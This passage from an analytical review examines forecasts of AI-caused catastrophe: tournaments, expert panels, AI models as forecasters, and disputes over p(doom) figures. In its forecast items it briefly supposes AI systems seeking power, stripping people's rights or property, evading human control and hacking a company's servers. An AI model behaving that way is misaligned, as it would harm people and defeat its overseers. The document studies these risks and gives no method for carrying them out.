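The Institute also points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would settle the matter, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. The two groups began from different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others to extinction, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the report attributed this to the position they were defending, since people who expect a break with the past have to explain how it would happen. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. That is fair as a general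 rule, but it doesn't help with choosing a reference class, and the sceptics' low figures depend on that choice too.

### Closer agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. The Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population and very low self-reported well-being. The groups' forecasts were again close, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

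Timing accounts for part of this. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. But the broader definition must have contributed as well. If the sceptics' 30% came from an equal risk in each of the thousand years, the risk over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe. Either they thought the danger would begin much later, or they expected most of the bad outcomes to fall short of an existential catastrophe. The medians do not show how much of the difference each explains.

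Rodriguez suggests in the interview that both views support many of the same precautions, though sceptics would see them as less urgent. That seems right for AI safety research, which could be useful whenever the danger comes. The suggestion is less convincing for a costly measure such as halting development now, because someone who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 has good reason to wait for more information.

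### Looking for early signs

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) set out to try to write questions that are better guides to extinction risk than popular forecasting questions. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and then which events, each with at least a 10% chance of happening, would change that probability a lot. A conditional tree arranges such events as branches, so that an interviewee can say what would matter next if an earlier event had already happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with exact rules for deciding the outcome.

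Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their probability of extinction if it did or didn't happen. The researchers calculated each event's value of information, which is high when the event is fairly likely and would probably change someone's mind. They expressed it as a percentage of the value of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction.

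| Event | By | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% |
| AI systems take basic rights or property from many people in a country | 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind current AI, reaches a set level | 2030 | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a power-seeking AI at a cost of over $5 million | 2050 | 1.59% |
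| Best of the popular questions from forecasting sites | various | 0.28% |

The rules are specific. For example, the event about rights and property counts as having happened if AI systems prevent at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of its population for more than a year.

On average, the questions due by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular questions from two forecasting websites. However, the websites did not choose their questions to predict extinction, and even the best new question was worth about a sixteenth of knowing the answer. The most valuable question was whether AI had caused deaths on a large scale, which is of limited use as an early sign because it would then be late to begin preparing. The superforecasters preferred questions about visible harm. Experts also valued questions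 about whether researchers had aligned AI, which might give earlier warning if anyone could measure alignment well.

Only eight people rated most of the questions, and they did so quickly, so the ranking could easily change in a larger study. The ratings also record how people expect to revise their beliefs. It is reasonable to doubt that they will revise them as much as they predicted, because the tournament failed to change minds.

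### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth measure was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

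| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Each of the four results favours the experts by between about 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but all four reflect the same improvement in language models, so the combined evidence is much weaker than that.

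The experts did not have the same advantage elsewhere. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical participant could not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits simple rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

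The Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of any long-run risk, including AI risk. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so this is a weak test of whether people who understand AI progress have better views on AI risk. But it does undermine the claim that good forecasters in general see little to worry about.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reached a similar conclusion from more recent forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared predictions with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most, while experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He thinks a reader would have done well to take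 their predictions for the next six months and allow six to 18 months for them to come true.

Todd reports his own mistakes. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. But Todd and most forecasters expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or the size of the economy, and so far it hasn't.

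Todd's "almost everyone" is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. Most of its other medians were also fairly close, though the one for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus competition had underestimated progress on such tests but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. Todd also took a side in the debate he is judging, having argued in March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, and some of the forecasts he scores were informal. Still, the superforecasters' figures were low both in the tournament and in his review.

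### Whether the record should decide whom to trust on risk

Some of the tournament's arguments for low risk assumed slow progress. Forecasters argued, for example, that larger models might stop improving and that advanced AI would then need new breakthroughs. Those arguments look weaker after four years of rapid improvement, and people who relied on them should now give a higher probability of catastrophe. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, compared with 9% for the experts. Anyone who expected powerful AI to arrive much later than it does has probably allowed too few years for it to do damage before 2100.

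We can estimate how large this correction should be. The sceptics of 2023 already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, so being certain of its arrival would raise their 0.12% only to about 0.13% if nothing else changed. An earlier arrival would add years of danger. When asked to assume AGI by 2070, the superforecasters still put extinction by 2100 at 1% and the experts put it at 6%, which gives a rough idea of how much those years matter. The superforecasters could therefore accept the whole argument about timing and remain well below the experts. Their other reasons for low figures, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places, do not depend on how quickly test scores rise.

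Forecasting what AI can do is also a different task from forecasting what harm it will cause. Test scores and revenue follow trends that a forecaster can extend. Harm depends on the goals AI systems acquire, who controls them and how governments and companies respond, and there is little data on any of these. In Todd's review, the same people underestimated test scores but correctly predicted that the economy would hardly change, so forecasters who are wrong about capabilities aren't necessarily wrong about harm.

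But this reply also weakens the case for trusting superforecasters. People give weight to their low estimates because of their record on elections, wars and prices over a year or two. If skill at forecasting AI test scores doesn't carry over to AI disasters, there is little reason to expect skill at forecasting elections to do so. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, which found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also forecast well over long ones. The same doubt applies to AI models, some of which have probably matched superforecasters on a test of short-range forecasting.

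The forecasting record is more useful for correcting parts of an estimate than for deciding which group to trust overall. A reader could use the experts' forecasts of how fast AI will advance, which have been more accurate so far, and then consider how likely each group thinks a disaster would be once advanced AI exists. Neither group's estimate of that likelihood has been tested.

More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030, but the ones about catastrophe will probably reveal very little about which group forecast better. The superforecasters gave a global catastrophe caused by AI a 0.01% chance by then, and the experts gave it 0.35%. If no such catastrophe happens, the result will favour the superforecasters by 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003 to 1. Whether AGI exists by 2030 will be a much better test of the groups' views on timing. Evidence that AI systems can evade human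 control, or repeated failure to find such evidence, would be a better test of their views on risk.

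## Human panels and AI models asked about the same catastrophe in 2026

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked human experts, and later AI models, how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe. The experts belong to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has answered regular sets of questions since June 2025. At its launch the panel had more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, as well as 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

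### What the panel expects

The panel answered its ninth set of questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). For a catastrophe from any cause, the medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. AI experts in the Institute's 2022 tournament had given AI 12% by 2100, but the Institute had chosen that smaller group differently, so the new 5% figure is weak evidence that experts have become less worried.

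The panel thinks a much smaller disaster is likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gives a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gives 70%, and the public 35%. A single airliner crash could kill 50 people. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. For the experts, that works out to an overall chance of about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

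### Slow and rapid progress

The Institute also asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median answers.

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
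| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These conditional figures separate how dangerous the experts think rapid progress would be from how likely they think it is. A reader who becomes convinced that AI will match the best humans by 2030 can take 10% as the panel's median estimate of the chance that AI causes a global catastrophe by 2100. Differing views on the speed of progress cannot explain all of the disagreement about AI risk. Soares put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 77%, far above the panel's 10% even if progress is rapid, so he must disagree with the panel about much more than speed.

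In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. They also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid world and roughly 30% in the slow one. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it will soon play some part in almost any disaster. They might count a pandemic as an AI catastrophe if terrorists had used a chatbot to help design the virus, while another forecaster might call it a biological one.

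Combining the conditional figures into one estimate requires a probability for each scenario, which the panel's early results did not provide. In late 2025 the Institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress, with a moderate scenario in between. Readers noticed that this misdescribed the question in two ways. The more serious error was presenting the answers as probabilities, when the experts had actually predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The report also left out that the choice was for the scenario that best matched reality, so "rapid" could be the right answer even if AI fell short of that scenario's description.

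An expert's probability for an outcome can differ from the share of the panel she expects to choose it. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it otherwise. The average share she expects is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The Institute penalised the square of each expert's error, so her best answer would be 26%, although her probability of rapid progress is 20%. At least one panel member said he had misunderstood the question, so the answers may mix shares and probabilities.

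The Institute corrected its wording, and now says the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". One of its researchers argued that the mistake had little effect on the overall results. That seems fair, since most of the panel's questions took a different form. However, the 23% and 28% are not suitable as weights for the catastrophe figures.

### Four AI models

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a website launched in September, publishes forecasts by AI models and updates them weekly. The first four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The Institute picks the eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability into one number, and takes only one model from each family. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads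 the results, and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

The headline figure is the unweighted median, which for four models is the average of the middle two forecasts. The table compares the models' forecasts from 10 September with the human experts' medians from May and June.

| Global catastrophe | Human experts | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.3% | 0.47% |
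| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' and experts' estimates differ mainly on AI. Subtracting the median for AI by 2050 from the median for any cause leaves 2.5 percentage points for the models and 2.2 for the experts. This is only a rough guide, because the difference between two medians need not match any individual's view. The models' medians also imply that the danger is greatest in the middle of the century, with an average risk of about 0.28% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half that over the following fifty years.

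For 2050, the models' estimates range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Three of the models are therefore fairly close together, while Opus 5 is below the human median. Fable 5.1 comes from the same company as Opus 5, but its estimate is at least three times as high, so a developer's training methods do not determine the estimate.

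The wording of the questions differed slightly. The panel was asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI, in which over a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period had died by the end of that period. The models were asked about an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the "proximate cause". Read literally, the panel's version also counts ordinary deaths, which amount to nearly 4% of the population in five years. That would make its threshold easier to reach, so this difference cannot explain why the humans gave lower figures. The timing may matter more, because the models answered about three months later, after AI agents had hacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, and could read the news coverage.

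### The models' record on short-range questions

The main reason to take these forecasts seriously is ForecastBench, the Institute's test of how well AI systems predict real events. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. A program writes the others from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and other subjects. Epoch AI points out that a model cannot have memorised the answers during training, because nobody knows them when the models reply.

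*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. By July 2026 that lead had nearly disappeared, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was around 15%. These results do not establish equal accuracy, particularly for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems.

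The comparison has other weaknesses. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it compares improving AI models with a two-year-old human result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and has an interest in their reputation, but the Institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the gap grows less reliable over time. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

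On market questions, the test also gives forecasters the current market price, and a system can score well by staying close to it. Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found that, after correcting for the number of comparisons, none had beaten the price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. No deep market exists for a catastrophe in 2050, so a model forecasting one has no comparable price to use.

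AIRO also uses different systems from the ones that reached parity. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, filters recent information, and combines several models' forecasts. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind such specialised systems. That gap may soon matter little, but it means there were no grounds for claiming that AIRO was as accurate as superforecasters at its launch, even on ordinary questions.

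The largest difference is the forecasts' time horizon. ForecastBench publishes preliminary results about ten days after a system is submitted and can place it on the main leaderboard after 50 days, while the deadline for a catastrophe by 2050 is more than 23 years away. Success over a few weeks shows that a system can find relevant information and weigh it sensibly, which should help with any question, but it doesn't show that the system can judge how governments and AI companies will behave in the 2040s.

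### Kinds of forecast that remain untested

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander asked an AI system from FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes and $8 of credit, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. A rival system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The agreement suggests that the systems reason much as a skilled person would, but all three forecasts could be wrong in the same way. Nobody can score them until 2040.

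*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses other gaps, drawing on conversations with researchers at the Institute. About a year earlier, the researchers had tested AI systems on conditional forecasts. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand what "if" required. The researchers thought the systems had probably improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. AIRO also asks models for conditional forecasts. The models expected the best score on the Epoch index to reach 176 by March 2027. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. An increase is plausible, but its size depends on the models' skill at conditional forecasting,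 which was weak in the Institute's earlier test.

A correct conditional forecast can still mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a policy. In Alexander's example, a party may win an election because the economy is already bad. If the economy stays bad, the party's victory will be correlated with a bad economy without having caused it. The same problem affects the human panel's figures for slow and rapid progress. When AI advances rapidly, companies may also be competing recklessly and governments may be leaving them alone. Those conditions could account for part of the fivefold difference in risk, so slowing AI down might reduce the risk by less than a factor of five. It might also reduce the risk by more, if people used the extra time to take better precautions.

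AI systems could separate such causes by considering many combinations at once. Ten factors with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but feasible for a machine with enough computing power. To check the results, the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing, and play it forward many times to see how often each outcome happens and what the change caused. This could reveal whether an AI system confuses causes with conditions. Because the game has fixed rules, success in it would be less reassuring about AI development, which follows no known set of rules.

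Progress in AI has been unusually hard to predict. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. He counts this forecast among their failures. If AIRO's models also underestimate AI progress, their risk estimates need the same upward correction as the tournament superforecasters' estimates.

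### Whether the models add new evidence

AI models are usually trained on a great deal of what people have written about AI risk, including their probability estimates. If a model's estimate is just an average of those, someone who already knows them learns nothing from it, and counting it as another opinion would count the same people twice.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment, five times each and without web access. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the researchers who answered the same question in 2023, that range was 0% to 70%. The models came from 33 developers but agreed far more closely than the researchers did, and newer models agreed more closely than older ones. The models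 mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the 10% is unlikely to be an independent judgement.

Some of his results are harder to explain by simple copying. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% among the cheapest models to 13.2% among the most expensive, which are usually the most capable. Perhaps more capable models assess the danger better, but they may also have learned more from the writing of people who worry about it. Letting a model reason for longer barely changed its estimate, though it raised the upper end of its plausible range. If the models were working out the answer from evidence, longer reasoning would probably have changed it more often.

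AIRO uses a different question and lets its models search for new information, so Kauk's finding does not directly apply to it. But AIRO's estimates of 0.47%, 6% and 12.3% are very close to the 0.35%, 5% and 12% that AI experts gave for the same dates in the 2022 tournament. This may be a coincidence, or the models may have found the Institute's best-known numbers on this subject and adjusted them slightly. The four models come from only two companies and were probably trained on much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had studied the question separately.

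A model can still be useful if it weighs existing opinions better than a reader would, or incorporates new evidence sooner. The Institute could test for copying by running the same models with human forecasts removed from their search results. If the estimates hardly changed, that would rule out copying from search results, although the models might still reproduce figures from their training data. Kauk suggests also withholding published estimates from training, which would be a better test but much more expensive.

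Repeated runs would also help to separate real changes in a forecast from random variation. In Kauk's data, only about half of the variation among single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings, and the rest came from differences between runs. AIRO's weekly changes need similar caution. The economist Tim Harford, in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), gives AIRO's forecast for 2050 as less than 5%, compared with 6% at the launch. If the forecast did fall by a percentage point or more within weeks, that is a large change for an event decades away, and it would be hard to tell whether it reflected new information or only variation between runs.

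### Testing the forecasts on smaller harms

AIRO also forecasts smaller losses from AI. Harford points out that people can observe these losses and may learn from them about larger risks. The forecasts cover cyberattacks, human-caused epidemics, and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. Once enough forecasts have resolved, the Institute can check whether the models are well calibrated on such harms.

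The two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable because they equate deaths and financial damage at different rates. AIRO treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could reach that level. At the same rate, 50 deaths would be equivalent to $110 million. The human panel's smaller event required either 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, about 900 times that amount.

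Exact rules can also exclude events that seem relevant. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count under the Forecasting Research Institute's rules because Anthropic had already released both models.

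The panel also forecast losses from cybercrime, and the first results will come soon. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion respectively in 2031. Comparing these forecasts with actual losses can show whether the panel understands how quickly AI helps criminals. It can show much less about the risk of catastrophe, because ordinary fraud could grow for years without making a disaster on that scale any more likely.

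By the panel's own figures, a single small disaster should change an estimate of catastrophe only a little. Any AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also count as the smaller event, which is one that kills at least 50 people. Someone who gives the smaller event a 62% chance by 2050 and the catastrophe 2% must therefore put the catastrophe at 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%, if told only that the smaller event will happen. McCaslin and colleagues chose their near-term questions by how much the answers would change people's estimates of extinction, which is a better criterion than the size of the loss.

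A record of many incidents would be more informative than one disaster. If AI accidents became larger and more frequent than the models had forecast, that would be a good reason to raise their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. A good record on small accidents would be weaker evidence for the low estimates, because an AI system capable of killing a tenth of humanity might behave quite differently from the systems that caused the accidents.

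## The "more than 10%" dispute and the case for and against stating a number

Forecasting panels define a catastrophe, set a deadline and usually collect forecasters' reasons. In September 2026, millions of people saw a probability of human extinction with much less context, in one sentence of a post on X by a researcher at Anthropic. People then argued about both the size of the number and whether anyone should state such numbers at all.

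### One post and its retellings

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that AI could kill all humans. He wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

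Hubinger's "more than 10%" was his own credence. It was a minimum, and it covered the period up to about September 2036. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reported this correctly, and noted that Anthropic had not adopted the figure and that Hubinger considered the risk from present models low.

Other retellings changed the speaker or the deadline. The title of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and deadline, although the article credits the estimate to Hubinger. *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), kept the ten years but attributed the estimate to Coxon. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later described his figure as the chance of extinction by 2030. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times'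 *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributed the estimate to several researchers and changed the deadline to "this decade", though the article below had both details right.

If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean about a 4.4% chance by the end of 2030, so changing the deadline to 2030 makes Hubinger sound more than twice as worried as he is. The actual difference is probably larger, because someone who thinks present models pose little risk must expect most of the danger to come later.

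Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped "more than" and added that the 10% applied "without proper safeguards". That condition changes the estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is 10% without proper safeguards and zero with them, and considers the two cases equally likely, has an overall estimate of 5%. Hubinger's post contained no such condition, so his figure presumably accounts for the safeguards he expects people to adopt.

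Some writers also failed to make clear that the estimate was Hubinger's own belief. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline published two versions of a story, one saying Hubinger warned that "there is" a greater than 10% chance and the other saying "he believes there is". Newport's title, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, turned one employee's estimate into a threat by the company. The British radio station Gaydio reported that Darren Jones, a former minister, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI.

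### What Amodei and Hinton meant

News stories set Hubinger's figure beside older ones from better-known people. The table shows how much the outcomes and deadlines differed.

| Speaker | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | More than 10% |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2025 | AI takes over | None reported | 10–20% |
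| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | About 2036 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hinton, October 2026 | AI causes human extinction | Next few decades | 10–20% |

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as giving a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes a range of 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Amodei did not say that there was a 25% chance of extinction, and either phrase could also describe a permanent dictatorship or a devastating war. But Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of extinction and lists Amodei's as 10–25%. If extinction is one of several ways for things to go really badly, 25% is an upper limit on Amodei's estimate of it. Hubinger's 10% is a lower limit, so we can't tell from these two figures which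 man is more worried about extinction.

Hinton won a Nobel Prize for work on the neural networks behind modern AI, and left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. The day after Hubinger's post, the BBC programme *Newsnight* asked him about the estimate. "A 10% chance seems not an unreasonable estimate to me," he said, as quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. He continued, "But nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate." He also said it would be very foolish to put the risk as low as 1%.

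These remarks are more consistent than they seem. A person who cannot choose between 5% and 50% can still think 1% is too low, just as someone who cannot guess an adult stranger's weight can rule out 20 kilograms. But the person guessing weights has seen thousands of adults. Hinton's stated reason was that people have never created beings that may soon be smarter than they are. That is a good reason to be unsure, but it does not by itself show that the risk is above 1%.

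In 2024 Hinton said that he personally put the existential threat above 50%, and that his public figure of 10% to 20% took account of other people's lower estimates. Averaging that public figure with his colleagues' estimates therefore counts the colleagues' views twice. In 2025, according to Fortune, he called the 10–20% a "wild guess", and said that experts could agree only that the chance of AI taking over was very likely above 1% and below 99%.

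Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research. DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, a Chinese account of Hinton's interview with the Guardian, reports his reply that he was not predicting anything and only wanted people to know that something extremely serious could really happen. He added that nobody would get into a car if told it had a 10% chance of rolling over. As warnings, 10% and 20% work equally well, and 5% might too. The number becomes a problem when someone uses it as an input to a calculation.

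### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on such estimates. They reissued the essay in 2026, when p(doom) had become a subject of public debate. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They say people forget to ask about AI because most risk figures they see come from a tested method, and they assume these do too. Yudkowsky made a related complaint about the colliders when he wrote that numbers should come from numbers.

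Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or personal judgement. Induction needs a reference class. They say past results are a very reliable guide for coin tosses, less reliable for car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might change by 20% with the choice of data, and less reliable still for political events. Tetlock has defended forecasting even for events that seem unique. Before 2015 no country had left the eurozone, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as one more failed negotiation or withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for politics. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties,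 which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it.

They concede that the difference is one of degree, which weakens their conclusion. If similarity to past cases declines gradually along the spectrum, it is natural to trust estimates less and less, with no obvious point at which they become worthless. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people know some relevant things, such as that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. So there is some evidence, but his examples don't show that it is enough to distinguish 1% from 10%.

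Narayanan and Kapoor's example of deduction is the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and found how frequency falls with size, so they can extend the pattern to impacts too rare for anyone to have seen. They use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. An estimate made by multiplying guesses about AI has no such basis, and their critics have no good answer to this point. Some researchers have predicted when AI will match people by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider those assumptions far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and the predictions don't address the question of control.

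The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the 2022 persuasion tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its type. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48, while three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less. The participants also gave written reasons that anyone could have produced, such as that AI might wipe people out by accident while cooling the planet to help computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they deny that it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than a reader's.

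### Whether a track record could help

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust by being right about other things. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that someone with an excellent record of predicting elections would not persuade anybody that aliens were about to land. They also argue mathematically that past scores are not enough to tell whether a forecaster exaggerates the probability of rare events.

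Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it exactly, while G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two forecasters differ on only one question in 100. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, before F had a 95% chance of the better score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's exaggeration.

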